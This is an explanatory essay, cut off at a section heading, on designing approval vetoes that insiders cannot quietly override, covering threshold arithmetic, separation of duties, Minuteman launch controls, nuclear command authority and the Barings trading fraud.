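# Designing vetoes that a single insider, human or automated, cannot quietly override

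## What a veto against an insider has to do

A veto is the power to stop an action by refusing to agree to it. Organisations build vetoes into work in which one mistaken or dishonest person could do great harm, such as firing a missile, moving a bank's money, handling a dangerous virus or publishing software that millions of computers will install. Much of the danger comes from insiders, the people or programs that have legitimate access to a system. Locks and passwords keep strangers out but do little to stop insiders, so the usual remedy is a rule that one insider's access is not enough to carry out the action.

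A protected action is one that the rules forbid any insider to carry out alone. A gate is a mechanism that allows a protected action only when the required approvals are present, such as a vault door with two locks, a payment program or a clerk with a checklist. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice written for Sandia National Laboratories, separates engineered controls, in which hardware or software makes circumvention difficult, from human controls, which depend on people following a procedure. An insider can ignore a procedure in a moment but needs tools, time or help to get through a door with two locks.

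Under a two-person rule, a protected action needs two authorised people acting together. Either person adds little beyond a signature if they cannot tell a right step from a wrong one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *two-person control* requires both people to watch and control the material at all times, and each to be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures".

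Separation of duties means dividing a task so that whoever proposes or performs a step cannot also approve or record it. In banking, the maker enters a transaction and a different person, the checker, must confirm it. The division can apply to each transaction instead of to job titles. A clerk may then prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as she never issues a cheque for a voucher she prepared.

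The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, expects managers to divide work so that no one person controls all the critical stages of a process. This defends against one insider acting alone, but GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* state that it cannot absolutely prevent fraud, because two or more employees may collude.

### Every approval rule is also a refusal rule

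Under a k-of-n approval threshold, an action needs approval from k of the n people who may give it. If n − k people refuse, the remaining k can still approve the action. One more refusal leaves k − 1, which is too few. The blocking set, the smallest group whose refusal stops an action, therefore has n − k + 1 members.

| Rule | Approvals that let the action through | Refusals that stop it |
|---|---|---|
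| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A 2-of-2 rule and a 2-of-5 rule both require two signatures, but one person can block a proposal under the first, while it takes four to block one under the second. The same arithmetic applies to missile launch votes in which several crews take part. Under a 2-of-5 rule, a proposer who is refused can ask the next person on the list, and the threshold doesn't require anyone to tell that person about the earlier refusal.

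The cryptographer Adi Shamir described this trade-off in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which showed how to enforce thresholds mathematically. He noted that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, but that requiring any k of a group's n members to agree, with k and n suitably chosen, lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. The paper begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, because each possible group of five must lack the key to some lock that everyone else can open, and there are 462 such groups. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

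Shamir's scheme divides a secret using points on a curve instead of padlocks. For a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single point leaves every height equally possible. For a threshold of k, the line becomes a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. If the secret is the key that signs a company's cheques, an insider with fewer than k points cannot overrule colleagues by rank or by ignoring the procedure, because the insider does not have enough points to recover the key and sign. The key is still exposed when it is first divided, because whoever divides it knows all of it, and at each signing, because the signing device briefly holds the whole key.

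The numbers in a rule can also overstate the protection. If the proposer counts as one of the two approvers, a 2-of-2 rule provides only one independent check. Weighted votes can mislead in the same way. In one of Shamir's examples, signing a cheque takes three shares, and each executive holds one, each vice-president two and the president three. The company can accurately call this a threshold of three, but the president can sign alone and all the others together cannot prevent it.

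In these schemes, a person can refuse only by withholding their share, and the action still goes ahead if enough other people supply theirs. Later cryptographers designed schemes in which a qualified minority can actively prevent everyone else from reconstructing the key, which is closer to what most people mean by a veto.

### From vaults to computers

Pedersen found the two-person rule in use a century before the Cold War's paired launch keys, which people often take to be its origin. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and kept the keys apart so that nobody on the train could open the safes. By 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association was complaining that people grew lax about such rules. Attendants at safe-deposit vaults often handled both keys to a box, sometimes with the customer out of sight, and the committee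 put this down to courtesy or laziness.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea into the standard literature of computer security in 1975 with *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called one of their eight design principles separation of privilege and credited it to an observation R. Needham made in 1973. They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can each take charge of a key, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The principle therefore included programs as possible key-holders from the start. The principles are still taught, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, showed the original page to a university class in computer security.

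Two of the other principles apply directly to vetoes. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless there is a positive reason to grant it. A gate built this way is now said to "fail closed", meaning that it blocks the action when a check is missing, broken or unanswered. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this design because a faulty mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to refuse access, which users soon report, while one that lists what to forbid tends to allow access, which people may never notice in normal use.

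Military computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets from people without clearance. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses worry more about authorised people who falsify records. In their model, users can change important data only through certified programs, much as a bookkeeper corrects a ledger by adding an entry rather than erasing one. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and someone must check that the list separates incompatible duties. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. Each program also writes to a log that users can add to but cannot alter.

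That October, computer scientists and auditors met for three days to work on a model of integrity in response to Clark and Wilson's paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Nash and Poland described a commercial product, widely used to protect financial transactions, that enforced a sensible separation of duties but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules, so their model is a poor pass-or-fail test. Its lasting value is probably that, besides the two keys, it covers the program that acts, the list of permissions and the log, any of which an insider who cannot get a second key can attack.

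### Six ways past a refusal

An insider who is refused can bypass the approval step, forge an approval, erase the refusal, change the approval step, replace whoever refused, or wait until silence counts as consent.

An insider can act without the gate only if some path avoids it, such as a maintenance account or a direct connection to the database behind the payment program. The general defence is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the gate. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US federal agencies choose their safeguards, applies this principle to the filters that inspect data moving between networks. The filters should be arranged in series, because parallel arrangements create chances to bypass a filter or never invoke it.

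A forged approval can be a borrowed password, a second account in the same person's hands, or a copied key. The railway's gold was stolen with copied keys, though both locks worked properly. According to the thief's later confession, which Pedersen retells, a railway employee supplied a wax impression of one key, and the thief made an impression of the other, which was in an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone. Reusing a genuine approval for something the approver never saw has the same effect, so every approval should name the exact payment, file or version it covers.

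A proposer can erase a refusal by deleting the "no", or by withdrawing the request and submitting it again as if it were new. The defence is to keep a record outside the proposer's control. NIST therefore wants different staff to administer access and audit records.

Changing an approval rule is often easier than getting around it. Someone with access to the right settings can lower the threshold from two approvals to one, add an exception, or edit the program that counts approvals. NIST's control *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* includes an option that requires two qualified people to approve and carry out changes to selected components, both skilled enough to judge whether the change is the one their organisation agreed to. Without a control like this, one person could rewrite a rule that requires two approvals for a release, then release alone.

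Replacing an approver who refuses may take a dismissal, a transfer or only a new duty roster. An insider can also get around a refusal by adding approvers. For example, enlarging a 2-of-2 panel to 2 of 5 raises the number of refusals needed to block a request from one to four. NIST recommends rotating approval duties among staff to make collusion harder, but rotation also gives whoever controls the roster a respectable reason to reassign a stubborn approver. A fixed schedule, or a rule that a pending request stays with the people who first received it, would limit this while keeping most of the benefit of rotation.

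If a request passes automatically after a deadline, an insider can get it through by submitting it when the approver is ill, asleep or busy with other requests. A gate that fails closed, blocking each request until someone approves it, prevents this but causes delays.

### Open and quiet overrides

A quiet override gets past a refusal without those who refused, or anyone responsible, learning of it. When an override is open, whoever refused can protest, and colleagues can reverse the action, discipline the insider and fix the veto. After a quiet override, nobody knows to do any of this, so the insider can repeat it while everyone else keeps relying on a veto that no longer works. If the insider forged an approval, the records will also show that whoever refused had agreed.

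Suppose an insider keeps overriding refusals until someone notices, and each override has the same independent probability d of being noticed. The expected number of overrides is 1/d, which is one if every override sets off an alarm and twenty if colleagues notice one in twenty. In the gold robbery, officials discovered the theft through a separate measurement when they weighed the boxes at Boulogne and found one about forty pounds lighter than it had been in London. They knew gold was missing sixteen months before the thief gave his account of the copied keys.

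An alarm raised after an irreversible action, such as launching a missile or releasing a file that strangers then download, protects only against the next attempt. For such actions, the veto has to either block the insider or raise the alarm early enough for someone to step in, for instance during a compulsory delay before the action takes effect.

Some overrides are legitimate. NIST advises agencies to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety may demand an immediate response. The usual solution is a break-glass procedure, an emergency way past a control that works at once but raises an alarm and leaves a record. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. To resemble a break-glass procedure,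 that door would need an alarm, because without one an insider could use it unnoticed. The emergency route should also close automatically. NIST's catalogue provides for emergency computer accounts to be automatically removed or disabled after a set period, rather than at an administrator's convenience.

### When both approvers make the same mistake

A gate can also let a bad action through without being overridden, if the approvers make a mistake. Suppose each of two approvers wrongly approves a dangerous request with probability 0.01. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 dangerous requests. If the proposer can instead collect the two approvals from any of five such people, the probability that at least two of them are wrong is about 0.001, ten times higher.

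Independence is a strong assumption. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several supposedly independent checks at once, such as a falsified test report that both approvers read. Suppose a cause of this kind fools both with probability 0.005, and that otherwise their errors are independent as before. The probability that both wrongly approve is now

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051,

or about once in 196 dangerous requests. That is some fifty times worse than the independent figure, and the shared cause accounts for 98 per cent of it.

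In the example, the shared cause also raises each approver's own error probability to about 0.015. Holding that total at 0.01 only lowers the probability that both err from 0.0051 to 0.0050, and the second approver is then wrong about half the time when the first is. In the original example, adding a third approver exposed to the same cause lowers the probability that all of them err to 0.0050, while halving the probability of the shared cause lowers it to 0.0026. Given these numbers, an organisation that can afford only one improvement should make its approvers less alike before it hires another.

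Coercion, like error, can be a common cause of failure. In December 2004 robbers took £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two officials held keys to the vault. Pedersen recounts that the gang took hostages from both men's households, so a single plan gave it access to both keys. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, an employee had told the robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault combination, and the robbers threatened both guards together.

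NIST considers two software filters independent if they run as separate processes and use different code and supporting libraries, as two image filters built on different vendors' software would. Human approvers likewise need to rely on separate evidence and answer to different people. If both read only the proposer's summary, one misleading paragraph can lead both to approve.

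## Missile launch crews and the limits of one refusal

The US Air Force keeps about 400 Minuteman III nuclear missiles in silos on the northern Great Plains, and pairs of officers staff the underground launch controls day and night. These officers are the insiders the launch rules must guard against. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five launch control centres, or capsules, with a crew of two in each. Each crew looks after ten missiles but can send a launch command to any of the squadron's 50.

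### From the order to the launch

Only the president can order a launch. Knight-Boyle traces the order down to the crews in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The president reads a code from a plastic card to prove his identity to a military command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon. Staff there turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. They can send it within a minute.

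In each capsule, the two officers open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the order came through the proper channel, but the officers still don't know why the president gave it. They enter the number of the strike plan, because in peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean, and then use the unlock code to enable the missiles. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the Air Force's 90th Missile Wing, quotes Major Picinni, a code controller, who compares this step to cocking a pistol. Turning the keys does not launch a missile that the crew has not enabled.

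At the launch time, the officers turn their keys together. In the preserved capsule Delta One, the two switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, too far for one person to turn both. Wiese writes that in today's capsules the crew has to turn a key and three switches at the same moment, which takes four hands.

A proper key turn counts as one launch vote. The 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* explains that a crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in the squadron, but each missile needs two different votes to launch. A missile can leave its silo as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall or disarm it in flight.

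### Counting refusals

Suppose for now that no aircraft takes part in the vote. A launch needs votes from two of the five crews, a 2-of-5 threshold, so the blocking set has four members. Three refusing crews cannot stop the other two from launching, but four can prevent a launch because the remaining crew cannot launch alone.

Both officers in a capsule must turn their keys for their crew's vote to count, so either one can block it by not turning a key. Four officers who refuse can stop a launch if each is in a different capsule. If the same four fill two capsules, the other three crews still have one more vote than a launch requires.

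Knight-Boyle writes that a launch would go ahead even if six officers refused. That is true only if the six make up three whole crews. If they came from more than three crews, at most one complete crew would remain, and the launch would fail.

| Officers who refuse, out of ten | Possible groups of that size | Groups that stop the launch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 210 | 80 | 38% |
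| 5 | 252 | 192 | 76% |
| 6 | 210 | 200 | 95% |
| 7 | 120 | 120 | 100% |

Officers who refuse cannot place themselves where they would have the most effect, because the duty roster has already assigned them to crews. Even if every officer in the squadron tossed a coin to decide whether to turn their key, both officers in at least two crews would turn their keys 37 per cent of the time.

According to the National Park Service, the second launch vote can come from an airborne command post instead of another capsule. One willing crew is then enough to launch, so blocking the launch requires at least one officer in each of the five capsules to refuse.

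The count also holds only if every capsule can reach the missiles. In a common-cause failure in 2010, all five of one squadron's capsules lost reliable contact with their 50 missiles at once, and the crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the evidence pointed to a failed part in the main communications system.

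### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the problem behind these rules the always/never dilemma. As Lewis and Tertrais explain in *Pressing the Button* (2019), nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Requiring more approvals makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it also makes a legitimate order more likely to fail, because anyone who must agree could be dead, asleep, out of contact or unwilling.

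An invented example gives a sense of the trade-off. Suppose that one officer in a hundred would refuse a lawful order, that one in a hundred would join an unlawful launch, and that each decides independently. Leave the unlock code aside. The chance that a squadron fails in each direction then depends on how many votes the missiles require:

| Votes needed from five crews | Chance that enough crews join an unlawful launch | Chance that refusals stop a lawful one |
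|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 320 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 13,000 |
| 5 | practically nil | 1 in 10 |

When a launch needs votes from two of the five crews, rogue launches and failures to carry out a lawful order are both rare. Giving every crew a veto would make a rogue launch almost impossible, but about one lawful order in ten would fail. The real figures are unknown, and the assumption that crews decide independently is weak, since all five have the same training and read the same message.

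The Air Force calls the "always" side positive control and the "never" side nuclear surety. A crew can withhold its vote, and it can also try to inhibit a launch. Wiese reports that several capsules can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, and presents this as a deliberate part of positive control. Such an override is hard to avoid, because if one crew's inhibition were final, a single disloyal or mistaken crew could disarm 50 missiles, and an enemy could do the same by winning over just two officers.

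It also limits what an honest crew can achieve, because two rogue crews acting together could perhaps override a third that tried to stop them, just as two loyal crews could override a disloyal one. The better protection against rogue crews is the unlock code, which they would not have.

The Air Force also chooses its officers to guard against both failures. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, monitors check that people with access to nuclear weapons are mentally and physically fit for the work. According to Wiese, this screens out people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. The screening lowers the risk of sabotage, but it also makes the crews more alike in their readiness to obey, so the five capsules provide a weaker check on a bad order than five independent crews would.

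Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. The two-person rule works well at dividing that ability among many people so that they can act only for whoever holds the authority. But launch crews are there to make sure that an order is genuine, and nobody designed their votes as a way for them to judge whether it is wise.

### Eight zeros and a sleeping officer

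The unlock code may have offered almost no protection during the Minuteman's first fifteen years. Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, maintains that until 1977 crews enabled their missiles with the panel set to 00000000. Every crew knew the number, and the launch checklist included a step to make sure the panel still showed it.

The Air Force contradicted Blair in a document for Congress, stating that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair answered with the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the eight thumbwheels on the panel are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and in the launch checklist the crew turns the enable switch without first entering a code. Unlock codes first appear in the March 1978 edition, which adds a step where a crew member dials one in.

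The phrase "under normal conditions" leaves the Air Force room for an exception, since nuclear war is not a normal condition. Blair replies that the old checklist had no step for changing the setting, and that he and thousands of other crew members remember it staying at zero. Whether the crews had the code matters more than its digits, and a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, shows that they did. In 1977 the command set out to end the capsules' "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from them. Until then, four officers in two capsules could have launched without an order unless another crew managed to inhibit the launch.

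The change came from Rivet Save, a cost-saving programme. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer launch officers, which meant more frequent shifts for those who remained, so it let one member of a crew sleep on duty to ease the load. That broke the two-person rule. Blair recalls that crews had already been sleeping on duty and that the Air Force had ignored it. Because one officer might now be awake alone, engineers installed a new panel that could enable the missiles only with a code from outside, which now arrives in the launch order.

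Strategic Air Command in effect gave up part of a human control that its crews were already ignoring and put an engineered control in its place. This was better protection against a rogue launch, because a crew that breaks every rule in the capsule still lacks the code, and so do all five crews together. Maintenance teams also change the codes every year, a job that takes up to 20 hours at a silo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so a stolen code does not stay useful for long.

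The code does not serve the second officer's other purposes, such as noticing an intruder. Air Force rules therefore let one officer nap only while the capsule's blast door is shut. *Leaving the door open to more scrutiny*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in April and May 2013 crews at two bases left the door open while one officer slept, and that the Air Force punished them. Blair also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. Many were mechanical failures, but some were deliberate breaches of the safety rules.

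### Locks inside the weapon

While the Minuteman's enable code unlocks the missile, a permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on the warhead or bomb itself, which will not detonate without the right code. The lock still works if someone takes the weapon from its missile or aircraft.

The United States developed these locks largely because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its allies. An American inspection team that visited airfields in Germany and Turkey found aircraft ready for take-off with nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot any pilot who tried to leave without permission, and a member of the team told him to shoot the bomb instead.

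Early permissive action links (PALs) were three-digit combination locks. Later models had four digits, so that two people could each know half of the combination, and later electronic versions accepted codes of six or twelve digits. Bypassing the lock was a bigger worry than guessing the code, because the first PALs were only attached to a weapon's electrical circuits, and someone with tools and enough time could have run a wire around them.

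Weapons designers responded by burying the lock deep inside the weapon and enclosing the lock, or the entire weapon, in a protective skin. Anyone who pierces the skin or enters too many wrong codes ruins the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. This is an extreme way to fail closed, because an insider who tries to bypass the lock makes the weapon unusable even if he has a full set of drawings.

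The armed forces resisted PALs partly because a weapon that fails closed is useless to its owners if the code does not arrive. They later accepted the locks partly because locked weapons are safer to disperse, and dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy. But in 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, probably Greece and Turkey, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller American nuclear weapons still had no PALs. Fitting PALs to the rest took two more years.

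The Navy resisted coded launch controls the longest. Submarines are hard to reach by radio and hard to capture, so the Navy relied on procedure instead. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch takes the captain and three other officers. Until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded control device to the fleet's missiles, submarine crews who had lost contact with their commanders still had some technical ability to launch. Their two-person rule was stricter than the one in a Minuteman capsule, but everyone it depended on served aboard the same submarine under the same captain.

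### The aircraft and the silo switch

The Air Force has also planned for the possibility that launch crews are dead or disloyal. E-6B Mercury aircraft carry equipment that can launch Minuteman missiles by radio. Picinni told Wiese that these aircraft could fire the missiles even if every missileer in the complex were compromised. In that case, all ten officers in a squadron could refuse and still not stop a launch.

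The missiles do not normally monitor for launch commands from aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that crews receive a prompt every six hours and have ten minutes to answer it with what amounts to a stand-down order. If nobody answers, the missiles start monitoring for a command from an aircraft. They do not launch by themselves, and the aircraft must still send a valid code. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot, added that the crew in any other capsule can answer a missed prompt and that no command aircraft are routinely in the air waiting for one.

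If Hopkins is right, one crew that keeps answering is enough to keep the missiles from accepting launch commands from aircraft. A squadron that refused to launch might therefore be able to hold off an airborne launch for a while by continuing its routine. This is an inference from the published accounts, though Picinni's remark suggests that the Air Force has some way of switching the missiles over when it no longer trusts the crews. In either case, the signal is meant to keep silence from blocking a launch, because dead crews would otherwise block it just as refusing crews would.

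The strongest veto in the system is a safety switch in the silo. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* describes how maintenance workers turn a key in this switch and pull out a locking pin before they work near a missile. The switch opens a circuit so that a launch command can't ignite the first-stage motor, though the launch crew can still monitor the missile. No number of launch votes can close the circuit again, because someone has to do it by hand in the silo.

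The switch works on one missile at a time. To enter a silo, a maintenance team identifies itself to the local capsule by telephone, receives the combination for the hatch, and then waits an hour for the hatch's security plug to open. The switch is therefore of little use for stopping a launch already under way. Blair describes a cruder Cold War measure for such emergencies, in which a security team would park its truck on the silo lid in the hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid slid aside.

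The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the Air Force to use the switch in advance, on every missile, so that no president can launch them within minutes on a false warning. The precedent is from 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert and crews turned the switches in no more than two days. Estimates of how long it would take to put the whole force back on alert range from half a day to four days.

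Greg Weaver, a former nuclear strategist on the military's Joint Staff, gave Knight-Boyle two objections to taking missiles off alert. He said that the guidance systems often fail to restart after technicians turn them off, and that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to get their missiles ready, which might tempt whichever side finished first to strike. The first objection seems weaker against the safety switch, which cuts the ignition circuit but still lets the crew monitor the missile. The second objection applies to any method that takes hours to reverse.

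### One person at the top

All these controls protect against someone who acts without the president's order, but not against the president himself. Knight-Boyle notes that he can order a nuclear strike even if every adviser in the room objects, and that the law does not require him to consult them. In a missile attack, he might have less than ten minutes to decide.

The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop a third atomic bomb on Japan without President Truman's express authority. Truman later said that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. In 1948 the National Security Council made it formal policy that the decision belonged to the president.

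As Soviet forces grew, the main reason for the rule became speed. President Eisenhower even authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. In 1961 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that this meant a subordinate could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents withdrew these powers, the last of them apparently in 1992. They had decided that delegation added too much risk of unauthorised use for a small gain in the certainty that the weapons could be used when needed.

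Wellerstein (2016), in *The President and the Bomb*, argues that the system's purpose is to enable the president to act, and that people who look for a check on the president misunderstand it. He recounts that in 1973 Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force dismissed him. If officers could ask that question during a crisis, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would be launched.

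General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, is more confident in the people around the president. He told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly to order a strike, officers at the command centre would ask why and bring in senior advisers. They would also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. He added that they should first ask for more information instead of saying no. Weaver also thinks a launch on a whim is very unlikely, but he sees little protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when a legal case for a strike is easier to make.

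This check depends on a handful of senior officers. Launch crews cannot supply it because they know almost nothing about an order's background and must presume it is lawful. An officer who disobeys a lawful order can face years in prison, or death in wartime, so even one who doubts an order has strong reasons to comply. A determined president also faces no physical obstacle, unlike a rogue crew, which lacks the necessary code.

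Two episodes suggest how officials might improvise. Knight-Boyle relates that in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's state of mind, told commanders to check any nuclear order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Wellerstein considers the story unsubstantiated, although Schlesinger's obituary in the *New York Times* reported that he had confirmed it. The second episode is better documented. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, told those involved in launch procedures to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to stop such an order, and the officers below them had no duty to wait for their approval.

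### Proposals for a second approval

Members of Congress and scholars have proposed several ways to require someone else's agreement, mostly for a nuclear first strike:

- Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require approval from Congress. They reintroduced their bill in January 2025, and Markey (2025) also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defence bill.
- Representative Scott Peters would have the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and legal.
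- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who published their plan in 2017, would have the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Either could name a deputy to do it, and the rule would lapse during an enemy attack.

Knight-Boyle criticizes all three proposals. The Markey and Lieu bill might unconstitutionally limit a commander-in-chief in a war already under way, and presidents have often used force without asking Congress. The certification plans depend on deciding what counts as a first strike or an enemy attack, and a dispute over that could cause delay and weaken deterrence. They would also give unelected officials a veto over an elected president. Under a general two-person rule, the second person might be dead, unreachable or unable to agree with the president, which could leave the country unable to respond to an attack. If that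 person is a cabinet member, the president will have chosen them.

The objection about delay is weaker for a first strike than for retaliation. Knight-Boyle herself notes that there is no time pressure when the president starts the process and no attack is under way. A president could falsely claim that missiles were on their way, but the officers who receive the order also see the early-warning data. Cases in the middle of a war are harder, because a first strike and a response to imminent attack may look much alike.

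Letting any one of several officials give the second approval would resolve most of the worry about unreachable people, but a launch would then be blocked only if all of them refused. The president's power over appointments is a harder problem, because a president can dismiss a defence secretary who refuses. The objection that these officials are unelected also applies to the existing system. As Lewis and Tertrais point out, the power to launch already passes to unelected members of the cabinet if enough leaders die.

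Lewis and Tertrais propose a milder rule that would require the president, when time permits, to confer with the vice-president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, none of whom would have a veto. Their study of all nine nuclear-armed states found no evidence that adversaries consider collective decision-making less credible, which counts against the argument from deterrence, although no nuclear war has tested this. Consultation would ensure that at least three senior people learned of the order before the crews did, while they could still object, but it would not stop a determined president.

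None of these plans would change the technical controls on a launch. A legal duty to obtain a certificate is a human control, and it would depend on the same few officers insisting on seeing one. Replying to a reader, Wellerstein suggested that a real check would have to be part of the technology. If the launch message needed codes from two people, for example, the president would be in much the same position as a launch crew. Wellerstein also acknowledged that two people who must both act may be unable to, or may disagree.

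Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the risk. Her objections show that every alternative has drawbacks, but not that these are worse than the drawbacks of leaving the decision to one person, and nobody has good figures for comparing the two.

American strikes on Iran, which began in February 2026, revived the debate. In April, Peters (2026) was still urging Congress to pass his bill, in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*. He conceded that the bill might slow a president down in a crisis and that its exception for launching on warning weakens it, but defended it as a compromise between the two dangers. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war had raised the risk of an unwise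 nuclear order.

Congress then tried to restrain the war itself. In June both chambers called for an end to it in a nonbinding resolution, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). The votes were 215 to 208 and 50 to 48, but the fighting continued because the resolution had no legal force, as The Steady State and Curlee explain in *Hold Fast* (2026). In November the Senate rejected another attempt to limit the president's power to strike Iran, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* (2026). None of these votes dealt with who may order a nuclear launch. In testimony that Klippenstein published in September in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026), Pentagon undersecretary Elbridge Colby said the department has been giving the president more nuclear options.

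## Traders who controlled their own records at Barings and Société Générale

Prices move within seconds, so a bank can't hold up every trade until a second person approves it. Instead, a trader usually commits the bank's money alone, and other people check the trade afterwards. Those checks work only if the trader cannot control the records the checkers use.

### How a trading bank divides the work

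The front office buys and sells. The middle office checks what traders have entered in the computer and works out their positions and daily profits. The back office confirms each trade with the counterparty, the firm on the other side, and settles it by moving the money and securities. Risk controllers compare positions with the bank's limits, and accountants compare the traders' figures with the bank's books. Internal auditors examine all of this work and report to someone outside the trading business.

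| Duties kept apart | Fraud the split is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Trading and confirmation | Inventing a trade or misstating its price, because the counterparty would not confirm it |
| Trading and settlement | Hiding a loss or diverting money, because someone else sees the actual payments |
| Trading and risk control | Betting more than the bank allows and understating the size of the bet |
| Trading and accounting | Reporting profits that the books do not support |
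| Auditing and everything it examines | Managers tolerating weak controls or covering them up |

### Leeson in both offices

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of losses at a subsidiary in Singapore. The official British inquiry published its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised them for Parliament in a statement recorded in Hansard (1995).

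Nick Leeson was the subsidiary's general manager and head trader, and also ran its back office. He had risen through settlements, and according to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed* he had developed and installed a back-office system himself. He was authorised to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying futures on one and selling them on the other. Futures are agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, and a trader who holds equal and opposite contracts loses little whichever way the market moves. Leeson instead bet on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds. He also sold options, which exposed Barings to unlimited losses.

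Leeson put the losses in account 88888, nominally an error account, where a firm parks mistaken trades until its staff sort them out. An independent back office would have asked why the account kept growing, but this one worked for Leeson, who could change the number and details of the trades that London saw. According to Clarke, Leeson began hiding losses almost as soon as he arrived in 1992. The hidden losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million when the bank failed. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

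Leeson could falsify his own records, but he still needed cash to cover his losses. Exchanges collect cash, called margin, from anyone whose open positions are losing value, and most of Leeson's margin money came from London. Managers there sent it without checking his requests against any known trades. They generally believed they were lending to clients, and did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral. Risk.net's *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* describes how Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who investigated for the Singapore government, found that a Barings company had received details of the margin calls every day.

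### The audit that changed nothing

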